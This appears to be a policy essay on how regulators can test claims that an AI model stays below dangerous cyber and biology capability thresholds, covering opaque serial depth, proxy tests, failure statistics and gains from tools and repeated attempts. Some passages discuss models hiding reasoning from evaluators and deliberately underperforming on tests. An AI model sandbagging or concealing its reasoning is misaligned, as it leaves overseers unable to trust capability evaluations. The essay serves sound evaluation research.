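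The larger difficulty for the developer is finding a lower bound on the number of steps in the attack to compare with the 240,000. The expert's 20 hours do not provide one, because the expert may spend much of that time reading, waiting and trying ideas that fail. The bound has to hold for the shortest route that works, even if nobody has thought of it yet, and one guessed password could make that route very short. If maths benchmarks have no known ceiling, even though each question has fixed wording and a single correct answer, a company network is unlikely to have one soon. The model could also use a short command to start a program that does millions of steps of its own.

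An attacker can remove the cap by restarting the model repeatedly, having it write notes at the end of each run and giving it those notes at the start of the next. Suppose a million tokens cost $5, including rereading the notes. Claim A's budget of $5,000 would then pay for a billion tokens, or 250,000 runs, and the longest sequence would be 60 billion layer steps. Generating the tokens at 50 per second would take about 230 days, within the claim's 12 months.

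### Opaque serial depth

Depth is more useful for estimating how much a model can work out without writing anything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do between points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. The paper measures this length in basic operations instead of layers because researchers disagree about what counts as a layer in unusual designs.

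Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17).

L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model), and S is the length of the text. Both logarithms are rounded up to whole numbers. The logarithms appear because adding n numbers two at a time takes about log₂ n rounds. If the fictitious model has a width of 6,400 and accepts texts of up to 32,768 tokens, its depth is about 60 × (52 + 15 + 17) = 5,040. Doubling the maximum text length would add only 60 to the depth.

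A developer can calculate this depth before training. The result is an upper bound, since a different arrangement of the same calculation might be shallower, but for a ceiling it is better to overestimate than underestimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that does the calculation in seconds and gives figures about 28 percent higher than calculations by hand. The counting rules make a larger difference. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, their rules give 4,490, while those of Sheffield and colleagues give 1,954 because they allow more powerful basic operations. A regulator should compare only figures calculated by the same rules.

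A model's depth does not track its capability. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 dates from 2023, while GPT-6 Astra was capable enough to break into AISI's hardened network. Sheffield and colleagues also estimate from open-weight models that depth would grow by only about 22 percent a year if frontier training compute continued to grow fivefold a year. A regulator who measured capability by depth would see almost no change in years when models learned to do much longer tasks.

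Low depth can still help a regulator interpret other evidence. A test of Claim A is weak evidence if the model deliberately underperforms. Sheffield and colleagues argue that complicated plans, such as behaving well in training to gain power later, seem to need many steps in sequence, so a shallow model would have to write some of those steps down where an evaluator might notice. The argument is weaker if the model's text has become hard to understand, which reinforcement learning can cause without changing the calculated depth. Sheffield and colleagues count text as interpretable if the model learned to produce it from human material and nobody has since trained the model to use the text as a code for its internal states.

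Some designs allow much longer unwritten reasoning. In COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, the model feeds its internal state back into its first layer instead of choosing a token, so 1,000 steps multiply the depth of this reasoning by 1,000. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing a token. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. If a model can store internal states and read them back in later sessions, its number of layers no longer limits the depth of its unwritten reasoning.

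The figure can depend on judgement even when the architecture is public. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, refines a whole passage over many rounds instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people cannot interpret the information passed between rounds, and 1.1 times if they can. A high figure may also be harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, gets most of its depth from a repeated adjustment that handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues regard the model's high score as a flaw in their measure.

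### When a narrow model is really narrow

A developer may be able to argue that a model cannot carry out an attack because it was built for something else. Under the European Commission's guidelines, for example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess or predict weather falls outside the rules for general-purpose models if it can do only that. A speech transcription model trained with the same compute meets the Commission's initial test because it generates text, but it also falls outside the rules if transcription is the only thing it does well.

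In each example, the exemption depends on what the model can competently do, which its architecture alone does not establish. The Commission pays special attention to language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It says no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities.

The chess model is the easier case. It takes a board position and outputs one of a few thousand possible moves. Someone could write a program that translates those moves into computer commands, but the commands would be useless because the model learned to choose moves that win chess games. The speech model can output any sentence. Its training also taught it which words tend to follow others, and its developer may have started from a general language model. Until the developer discloses where the parameters came from, a regulator should treat the model as a language model with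 an unusual input.

Restricting only a model's output does little to limit its capability. If a capable general model could answer only yes or no, a user could still extract a 100-character command with 700 questions, because seven answers are enough to identify each character in an alphabet of 128 symbols. The restriction makes the model slow and inconvenient to use, but a program can ask the questions automatically.

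A narrow model can still specialize in something dangerous. The protein and genome models described earlier cannot discuss biology in English and would fail the questions in Claim B, but their abilities may be more useful to someone designing a virus than the ability to answer those questions. A regulator therefore has to consider what a narrow model was trained for, as well as how narrow it is.

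### Designs intended to be limited

Some researchers want developers to start with architectures that lack a dangerous property. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, traces the most acute risks to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre would hold developers of such systems liable for harm even without proof of fault. A developer could avoid this strict liability by making a case that its system is weak, narrow or passive. His examples are a personal assistant with limited abilities, a self-driving car, and a highly capable general system that can't do much on its own initiative. As a backstop, he would cap total compute at 10^27 FLOP and running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second.

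This division is useful because a developer only has to show that one of the three properties is absent. However, some properties are easier to add later than others, and autonomy often comes from the software around the model. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, for example, is a passive design that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. But a short program could ask a passive model which command a skilled attacker would enter next, enter it, and give the model the result. Since Claim A allows such software, the developer would have to show that the model answers these questions poorly, not just that it waits to be asked.

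A more radical idea is to find a type of AI that stops improving before it reaches human-level intelligence, and to require developers to use it above some compute limit. Such a "tuned dead end" would have to be useful enough for companies to adopt and impossible to extend by gradual improvements. It could still store more facts as it grew, but it would not get better at combining them. This would appeal to regulators because the limit would be part of the design, so nobody could restore the dangerous ability by removing a safeguard.

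Nobody has found such a design. Older statistical methods, such as those based on decision trees, stop improving where neural networks continue, but they probably write very poor text. One hope was that a method closer to ideal statistical inference could learn more from the same data and so compete with language models below the limit. The idea's proposer came to doubt this after concluding that language models probably already use their data quite efficiently. Proving that a design cannot be improved would also be a problem, since researchers may just not have found a way yet. Companies or individuals could also secretly train ordinary neural networks if they expected better results.

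### Limits in the weights and limits in the software

A limit supports the claim that a model is below the threshold only if the people covered by the claim cannot easily remove that limit. The table sorts the limits discussed so far by where they are and what it takes to remove them.

| Limit | Where it is | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers | Architecture and weights | Add or repeat layers and train the model to use them |
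| Only chess moves as output | Architecture and weights | Replace the output layer and retrain on other data |
| Maximum text length | Partly weights, partly software | Change a setting, usually with some further training |
| 4,000 generated tokens per run | Software | Change one number |
| No tools | Software | Connect the model to a command line |
| Acts only when asked | Software | Write a loop that keeps asking |

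If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, customers cannot change the software limits, but someone who stole the weights could. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove those limits in minutes, so the 4,000-token limit and the ceiling of 240,000 layer steps that depends on it no longer hold.

Limits in the weights last longer, but Claim A allows further training with up to 1 percent of the original compute, which is enough to train the fictitious model on 60 billion more tokens. A developer who relies on the number of layers has to show that this much training could not teach the model to use a loop or extra layers. Training with 1 percent of its original compute is unlikely to turn the chess model into a skilled attacker, because the model would have to learn language and programming almost from nothing. How much retraining a restriction can withstand is a better measure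 of its value than how severe it looks at release.

### What an inspector can read in the architecture

A model's configuration file usually lists the number of layers, the width, the vocabulary size and the maximum text length. An inspector can first check that these figures match the declared parameter count. A standard transformer layer has about 12 × d² parameters, where d is the width. If a model declared to have 30 billion parameters has 60 layers and a width of 6,400, its layers account for about 29.5 billion. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens adds roughly 0.6 billion, which brings the total close to the declared figure. A large discrepancy would point to missing components or a non-standard design.

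The file may not show how the program uses the layers, so the inspector also needs the code. If the code runs all 60 layers four times for each token, the depth is 240 layers, not 60. The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × N × D, assumes that the model uses each parameter once per token. If the loop was also present throughout training, the fictitious model's total would be about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.08 × 10^24.

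The inspector should then check whether anything besides text carries results from one token, session or copy of the model to another. Standard transformers cache earlier calculations only to avoid repeating them. But in one looped design that shares its cache between rounds, depth grows with every token, according to Sheffield and colleagues. The inspector should also check the vocabulary for added tokens with no human meaning, which a model could use for private reasoning. The inspector needs the training plan as well as the code to answer some questions, such as whether the developer trained the model to encode internal states as ordinary words.

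If the design passes these checks, the inspector can conclude that the fictitious model is an ordinary transformer and that long reasoning has to pass through its written text. The inspector can then reasonably compare it with other ordinary transformers, as the upper envelope and the Code's comparison test both require. For a looped model, a curve drawn from ordinary transformers could be too low, and the developer would need a reference model with a similar loop.

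The architecture provides even less support for Claim B. At 16 bits each, 30 billion parameters take up 60 gigabytes, while a closed list of a thousand short facts would fit in less than a megabyte. The model has plenty of room for the listed biology, so the claim still depends on the training data. The architecture file is also only the developer's description of a design, so the regulator needs separate evidence that the developer trained that design. This evidence might come from hardware that can confirm which program ran.

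## Using tests that stay below the threshold

Compute, data and architecture describe how a developer built a model, but a regulator also needs to see what the finished model does, particularly for Claim A. When evaluators cannot run the direct test, they can use safer proxy tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of checking whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen.

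Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a capability evaluation into four steps: choosing a measure of risk, building a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it, eliciting the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolating from that performance to the risk. It defines the result as an upper bound on how the model could score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes tests as giving a lower bound, since a completed task proves that the model can do at least that much. The two descriptions concern different steps. A score by itself is a lower bound, and it supports an upper bound only if the elicitation came close to the model's best performance and the extrapolation holds.

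A proxy test that is easier than the dangerous task supports a below-threshold claim when the model fails it. A model that passes may still be unable to do the dangerous task, as the gap between writing laboratory protocols and completing laboratory work suggests. A pass therefore removes one of the developer's arguments for the claim but doesn't show that the claim is false.

### A component the task cannot do without

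METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an example policy for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones, asks evaluators to look for tasks that seem to be prerequisites for a dangerous capability and that the model robustly fails. An AI that cannot do such a prerequisite task very likely lacks the dangerous capability. The model must still fail after a serious effort of the kind a malicious actor with the weights and code might make, including fine-tuning, the best available scaffold, useful tools and several copies of the model working together.

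Suppose nobody can take over the network in Claim A without moving from one machine to another, and evaluators build a small test of that step alone. The model then cannot complete the attack more often than it completes the step. However, a single attack may offer many chances to complete the step. If each attempt offers 20 chances and the budget covers ten attempts, the model gets 200 chances. To keep the probability of even one success below 10 percent, the success rate per chance must be below about 0.05 percent. Showing this would take about 5,700 consecutive failures. At an assumed $5 per trial, these would cost about $28,000, compared with $150,000 for 300 failures at the whole attack. The calculation is cautious because it assumes that a model that completes this step always completes the rest of the attack.

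The premise that the component is necessary can be wrong. The model might skip the step by guessing an administrator password, or the agent software might do the step for it. Evaluators can look for such mistakes by giving the component test to a model known to complete the attack, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls a positive control. If GPT-6 Astra, which broke into AISI's simulated network, failed the component test, then either the component is not necessary or something is wrong with the test. If it passed, the result would be consistent with the premise, but other models might still find a route that avoids the component.

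In biology, METR suggests having technical people without specialist expertise attempt safe tasks that require skills similar to those needed for the dangerous ones. Some participants would use the model and others would not. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of comparison should be a core safety measure because it shows how much a model adds to the harm people could already do with conventional tools. Claim A does not need human participants because the model acts alone. A claim about criminals using an AI assistant would need them, since a component test of the model alone would not be enough.

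### An easier rung on a ladder

Evaluators can also arrange tasks of the same kind by difficulty and test the model on an easier one. For Claim A, the tasks might be simulated attacks that take an expert 30 minutes, 2.5 hours, 5 hours and 20 hours. If the model fails the 2.5-hour task, evaluators infer that it would also fail the 20-hour one.

The inference holds only if the tasks have the same order of difficulty for the model as for people. A short attack might require a graphical program that the model cannot operate, while a much longer attack uses only text commands. The model could then fail the short attack but pass the long one, and the ladder would underestimate it. Evaluators can test the order on existing models. A single model that passes the 20-hour attack but fails the 2.5-hour attack would show that the ladder is unreliable.

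A partial result on the most difficult test is even harder to interpret. Suppose the attack has 20 steps, the model succeeds at each with 93 percent probability, and the attempt ends at the first failure. The model completes the whole attack in 23 percent of attempts, and it has a 93 percent chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts. But its average result looks like a clear failure, because it gets through only about 10 steps.

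Another model might have the same average but always fail at the eleventh of 20 steps, so it never completes the task. It may start to succeed if somebody gives it a tool for that step, especially if the last nine are easy for it. The average number of completed steps therefore cannot support Claim A by itself. Evaluators should also record where each attempt ended, then start the model just past that step and see how far it gets.

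Even when a model fails a test completely, evaluators may learn little about how far it is from succeeding. A regulator who had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy could not have told how much a later model, such as GPT-6 Astra, had to improve to succeed. Results on several easier attacks would have given some idea.

### A cheap general benchmark

The least dangerous option is to show that a model is far behind in general. METR's draft lets a developer treat a model as safe to develop and deploy, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, if it meets three conditions:

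1. The model scores below fixed limits on every one of a set of general benchmarks, such as school subjects, mathematics and programming. The limits are conservatively below the best results of early 2024.
2. It scores substantially below both human experts and the leading models of early 2024 on inexpensive tests related to weapons, cyber attacks and AI research.
3. The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

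If the model breaks any of these conditions, the developer must begin a fuller evaluation. These benchmarks resemble the Code of Practice's lightweight benchmarks, but the developer compares the model's score with a fixed score instead of a chosen reference model's score.

METR leaves the limits blank for developers to fill in and supplies reference scores. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts score 79 percent and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scores 57.4 percent. On BioLP-Bench, another protocol test, the average expert scores 38.4 percent and GPT-4o scores 20 percent. These gaps leave room for a limit that separates weak models from strong ones. There is much less room on eyeballvul, which tests whether models can find security flaws in code. The better of METR's two reference models scores only 14.1 percent, on a measure that combines missed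 flaws and false alarms. A developer that set a limit well below 14 percent would be comparing models in a range where all of them do badly.

This argument assumes that dangerous skills rise with general ability. Specialised training can raise a dangerous skill without raising general ability, which is why METR includes its third condition. That condition does not mention cyber attacks, so for Claim A a regulator should add a requirement that the developer has not trained the model on attack exercises. Otherwise a developer could train a mediocre general model to be a good attacker, and its scores on school subjects would not reveal this. General benchmarks offer even less support for Claim B, which concerns specialist facts.

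The argument also needs a wide margin below the threshold. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2, released in 2019, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but note that even for GPT-2 it is difficult to rule out danger from later improvements in scaffolding. They rate arguments from inability as potentially strong when the margin is large, and expect them to become harder to use as AI advances. For example, a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

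The fictitious model might not pass METR's screen. Small models have improved so much at mathematics that a 30-billion-parameter model from 2026 could exceed a limit based on scores from early 2024, even if it is far behind the best models of its own time. The developer then could not rely on this easy-to-run test, although exceeding the limit would not show that the model is dangerous. Raising the limit to keep pace with the frontier would be a mistake, because frontier models can now carry out the attack in Claim A. If the developer replaces the 2024 scores, the new limit should stay well below the score of the weakest model known to succeed at the attack.

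### What a run of failures proves

Whichever proxy the evaluators choose, they have to decide how many failures are enough. After n independent failures in a row, the exact 95 percent upper limit p on the success rate is still 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, it is approximately

p ≈ 3 / n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. It takes 299 failures to exclude a success rate of 1 percent, and 2,995 to exclude 0.1 percent. The table applies the exact calculation to Claim A's attack, at $500 per attempt.

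| Failures in a row | Upper limit on success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.1% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% | 99% | $5,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% | 97% | $15,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 5% | 74% | $150,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Almost none | 5% | $1.5 million |

Ten failures are therefore almost no evidence about rare success. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, makes the same calculation for eight published test suites. Seven have enough items to rule out a 1 percent rate, but the largest has only 2,100, too few to rule out 0.1 percent. Kaur studies how often models produce harmful text, and some of the suites measure something else, such as how often a model refuses harmless requests, but the same arithmetic applies to attempts at a task.

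*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, treats its title question as a one-sided statistical test. The evaluator sets a success rate p₀ in advance, then tests whether k successes in n trials are few enough to conclude that the true rate is lower. The paper applies this test to published data and finds that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a dangerous capability had too little statistical power to support the policy claims made alongside them.

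A test that allows no successes can also fail a model that is well below the threshold. Suppose the threshold rate is 1 percent and the model's true rate is 0.1 percent. In 299 trials, the model has a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once and so failing the test. If the test allowed up to two successes, the model would pass 97 percent of the time, but the test would need 628 trials to keep the same protection against passing a model at the threshold.

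Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, in which evaluators check the evidence after every trial and stop once it is strong enough. They calculate that it needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The test compares how likely the results would be at two success rates. If those rates are 1 percent and 0.1 percent, with a 5 percent limit on each kind of error, evaluators can clear the model after 326 consecutive failures. Each success adds about 250 failures to the requirement, and several early successes end the test with a finding against the model. A model whose true rate is 0.1 percent would need about 400 trials on average, roughly a third fewer than 628. Evaluators must set these rules before they start, because stopping whenever the results look good would invalidate the calculation.

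Testing several capabilities creates more chances for error. If a model sits exactly at the threshold for each of ten independent capabilities, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 40 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply standard corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error equally among the ten tests, leaving 0.5 percent for each. Ruling out a 1 percent success rate would then take 528 failures per capability instead of 299.

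### Why failures on one task set do not cover others

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the evaluators build 30 simulated networks and the model fails ten times on each. They have 300 failures, but the ten attempts on each network may not be independent. If the model's success depends entirely on the network, the evaluators effectively have only 30 trials. They can then conclude only that the model can break into fewer than about 10 percent of networks of that kind.

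Most cases fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians divide the number of trials by a design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how strongly results in a group resemble each other. With ten attempts per network and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 trials carry about as much information as 158 independent ones. The upper limit rises from 1 percent to about 1.9 percent. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly. Developers seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to do either. Anthropic reported, for instance, that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses per prompt, but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

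More trials will not help if the real networks differ from the simulated ones. If a model answers 60 percent of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, evaluators can predict about the same score on other questions from that set, but attackers do not choose their targets from it. A model could fail on every simulated network and still succeed on a common type that the evaluators left out. Failure on one distribution of tasks does not limit how well a model can do on another unless something links the two. Wu (2026) writes in an ICML paper that the field still lacks a clear theory of when a finite set of tests justifies a claim about a capability.

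A regulator can link the tests to Claim A by defining the population of company networks the claim covers and having an auditor draw the test networks from it at random. The developer should not see the test networks in advance. The result would apply to that population, which is narrower than "any company network" but which the auditor can check.

Every trial may also share a hidden fault, such as a broken command-line tool, in which case even hundreds of failures would not be evidence about the model's ability. A positive control can also reveal such a fault, because a model known to be capable would fail too. Kaur also uses the control to measure how strongly a failure counts as evidence that a model lacks the ability. Suppose a team of experts can elicit an ability in 90 percent of campaigns when it is present and appears to find it in 10 percent when it is absent. One failed campaign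 then divides the odds that the model has the ability by nine. If each prompt on a fixed list had a 0.1 percent success rate on a dangerous model and half that on an acceptable one, about 4,400 prompts would have to fail to provide as much evidence.

Skilled elicitation can therefore take much less work than a long list of prompts, provided that evaluators count trials properly. An expert who tries a hundred approaches, each based on the last result, has run one trial, not a hundred. For a second trial, another team has to start again without the first team's notes. Evaluators also need a source for the 90 percent figure, and Kaur notes that laboratories almost never report such figures. GPT-6 Astra would be a poor source for Claim A, because a model far above the threshold is probably easier to elicit than one just above it. Evaluators would need a control that can barely complete the attack.

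### How far below the line to test

A test close to the threshold gives more direct evidence, but it brings back some of the dangers of the direct test and leaves less time before an improving model might cross the threshold. According to CSIS, AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. If a doubling takes four months, that length would grow from 2.5 hours to 20 hours over the 12 months that Claim A lasts. If the fictitious model improved as fast as the whole frontier, its success rate on 20-hour attacks in a year would be about the same as its current rate on 2.5-hour attacks. For Claim A to hold all year, the model should therefore fail at 2.5-hour attacks now, by the same 1 percent standard. If cost rises in proportion to length, 299 attempts at these attacks would cost about $19,000.

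That margin is probably generous, since much of the frontier's progress comes from new models, while the fictitious model can improve only through better software and 1 percent more training. It could still be too small if one new tool removed the main obstacle. An attack's length is only one kind of difficulty, so the evaluators should check that the 2.5-hour attacks include the hardest individual steps of the 20-hour one.

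METR asks developers of more advanced models to publish two scores for each threshold. One is their best estimate of what a model at the threshold would score. The other is a lower early-warning score, and they are confident that a model scoring below it has not reached the threshold. For Claim A, the early-warning score would be the important one, and failure at the 2.5-hour attacks could define it.

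Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a way to think about how many tests should fill the gap. They place all tests on one scale of danger and estimate a model's level from the most dangerous test it passes. A function r gives the rate at which tests around each level detect an ability that is really there. If the model has reached level y, the probability that every result stays at or below a lower level x is

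exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y.

In an illustration by Bova and colleagues, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With moderately good testing at every level, the chance that a model rises to level 10 without anyone detecting the crossing is just under 10 percent. If the detection rate drops sharply above level 6, that chance increases to about 40 percent. If the threshold lies beyond the well-tested range, the chance exceeds 80 percent. These numbers are illustrative, so only the pattern matters. Good tests far below the threshold do not compensate for missing tests around it.

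A regulator who can't run tests above the threshold can still use the formula by acting on successes at a lower level. For Claim A, danger can be measured in doublings of attack length, with any success at or above 2.5 hours triggering a full review. A model that has reached the 20-hour threshold is three doublings, or units, above that trigger. If the tests in between have a detection rate of 0.5 per unit, the probability of missing the model is e^−1.5, or 22 percent. At a rate of 2 per unit, it is e^−6, or about 0.25 percent. The developer should therefore include several attacks of intermediate length rather than rely on the 2.5-hour test alone.

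The formula depends on assumptions that evaluators can't easily verify. It doesn't account for false alarms, requires danger to be measured on a single scale, and needs detection rates that Bova and colleagues acknowledge are usually hard to estimate. It would also be too optimistic if all the tests shared a weakness, such as the same poor agent software. Bova and colleagues list human behavior as another barrier, because people under a tight deadline may dismiss the first warning as a false positive and spend their effort justifying the dismissal. Deciding before the tests what will follow a success at each rung makes such a dismissal harder.

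### Forecasting from weak signals

Evaluators also want to know how close a failing model is to succeeding. METR's draft asks developers to fit trends relating performance on hazardous-capability tests to training compute or elicitation effort. Trends based on elicitation effort are useful for a finished model. If evaluators double the running budget several times and the score on a component test stays near zero, the model is probably further from the threshold than one whose score rises with each doubling. But when scores are at or near zero, there may be no trend to extend.

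Evaluators can use a small amount of fine-tuning to estimate how close a model is to having a dangerous ability. They train copies of the model on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples of a harmless component of the dangerous task and compare the scores. If 10 examples produce a large improvement, the untrained model was probably close to having the ability. If 1,000 hardly help, it was probably further away, although the examples may just have been poor. Running the same experiment on models that later acquired the ability would show whether these estimates can be trusted. Using a harmless component avoids creating training data for the dangerous task, but evaluators must assume that progress on the component carries over to the full task.

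Rare successes can also form a trend. A model's average success rate may hide a few prompts that work much better than the rest, and an attacker will look for those. In an invented example, the best of 10 prompts succeeds at a component 0.01 percent of the time, the best of 100 succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, and the best of 1,000 succeeds 1 percent of the time. If the pattern continued, the best of 10,000 would succeed 10 percent of the time. A real trend might flatten or rise more steeply, but an evaluator who reported only the average would miss it. Measuring such low rates by repeated sampling takes many attempts. For a short answer, evaluators with access to the model can instead calculate the probability the model assigns to it, but this is impractical for a long attack with many possible routes.

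Because forecasts go out of date, METR's draft requires a new evaluation at least every six months, and whenever a developer trains a model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. It also requires a written case, approved by a third party, before the developer scales up a leading model. The 1 percent of further training in Claim A would never reach the fourfold limit, but the six-month rule would require repeating the tests at least once before the claim expires, with the best agent software available by then.

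All these inferences weaken if a model can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. More trials may not help, because the model could underperform in all of them. Kaur points out that a positive control that tries its best would make the test look more sensitive than it is. Fine-tuning the model on the harmless component is a partial check, since a sudden jump in its score after very few examples may mean that it already had the ability. A regulator should ask for the fine-tuning result alongside the ordinary scores.

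## Allowing for what tools, running time and further training add

A capability ceiling applies only to the version of the model and the conditions that the evaluators considered. After the assessment, other people can run the model for longer, give it more attempts, connect it to better software or train it further. All of these can improve its performance without changing the record of the original training run. A regulator therefore has to allow for later gains, some of which may come from methods that don't exist yet.

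### Gains from outside the base model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that testing a model before release becomes less effective as more progress comes from outside its main training. They define these "non-model gains", without a formula, as capability improvements that come from neither pre-training nor standard post-training.

Their taxonomy has three main parts. Inference gain comes from using more compute while the model runs. Systems gain comes from additions such as tools, agent software or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer and testers did not have, such as classified data or an unpublished software flaw. Claim A excludes most asset gains because it specifies a standard attack machine and public agent software, so a regulator worried about foreign intelligence services would need a separate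 claim. Goemans and colleagues also expect future gains from continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing during use, so the model in use would soon differ from the one the evaluators tested.

One objection is that the base model still limits what better software can achieve, and that many striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that more people will be able to cause harm even if the maximum capability does not rise. That answers a concern about society as a whole, but a below-threshold claim is about the maximum capability of one model. A better reply is that small models can also gain a lot. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that performed on par with larger reasoning models when a new technique combined many of its attempts.

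Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had earlier tried to put such gains on a common scale. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with some addition as an unaided model trained with a larger amount, C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and maths. GPT-3 had about 20 times Toolformer's training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

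Most of the techniques in the review had gains above 5, and some above 20. Davidson and colleagues calculated these figures from other teams' results, often only as lower bounds, and don't have high confidence in any single one. A gain on one benchmark also doesn't mean the model improved by the same factor at everything.

### Longer reasoning

A model that runs for longer can plan more, check its work and recover from mistakes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this effect on cyber tasks. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take an expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack that takes an expert roughly 20 hours, like the one in Claim A. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

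If a million tokens cost $5, the $500 assumed earlier for one attempt at Claim A's attack buys 100 million tokens. A developer who tested with 2.5 million tokens per attempt would give the model a fortieth of what an attacker could afford. Evaluators should test at several budgets and check whether the score is still rising at the largest. If it is, AISI treats the result as a lower bound. The score may keep rising through every budget the evaluators can afford. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on two simulated attacks rose steadily with the logarithm of running compute, with no plateau.

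Running a model for longer helps most when it can check its own work, as it can with code. On a benchmark of health questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. Longer running time is therefore a bigger concern for Claim A than for Claim B, whose questions give the model no feedback.

### Many attempts

An attacker can also spend the budget on many separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

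1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries.

These attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the success. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) assumes a perfect verifier, which never mistakes a failure for a success. If a checking program instead wrongly accepted 1 percent of failures, a thousand attempts would produce, on average, one real success and about ten false ones. An attacker who can try all eleven loses little, and one who gains control of a network knows the attempt worked. Someone asking Claim B's questions can't easily tell which of a thousand answers is right without already knowing the biology.

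Treating runs as independent is also a strong assumption. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reported 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 difficult maths problems. The model solved 29 percent of them in an average run and 46 percent at least once. If it had had an independent 29 percent chance of solving each problem on every run, it would have solved practically all of them. Instead, it solved the easier problems repeatedly and kept failing at the hardest.

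*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the difference. For a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But over a collection with enough very hard problems, the average falls only as a power law, approximately

unsolved share ≈ constant / k^α,

where a smaller α means more problems that the model almost never solves. If α is 0.5, it takes four times as many attempts to halve the unsolved share. A regulator who sees this average flatten should not infer that repeated attempts have stopped helping on every network. Against one particular network where the model has a small chance, the risk continues to rise quickly.

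Epoch AI also ran 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems. None succeeded, but Epoch AI acknowledged that this result could not distinguish problems the model cannot solve from problems it is very unlikely to solve. A model with a 50 percent chance of completing each step of a ten-step problem would need about 709 attempts to have a 50 percent chance of solving it at least once.

Falling prices make repeated attempts a particular problem for Claim A, which limits the budget in dollars. At $500 per attempt, the $5,000 budget covers ten attempts, and a model that succeeds on 1 percent of them narrowly meets the claim. At $50, it would cover 100 attempts, and the chance of at least one success would rise to 63 percent. The developer should therefore forecast the price for the 12 months the claim covers, and the evaluators should test at the number of tokens that $5,000 is likely to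 buy at the end of that period.

### Tools and surrounding software

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day in September 2026. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that the model must work out without instructions, and the score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with another, although its parameters were the same in both tests.

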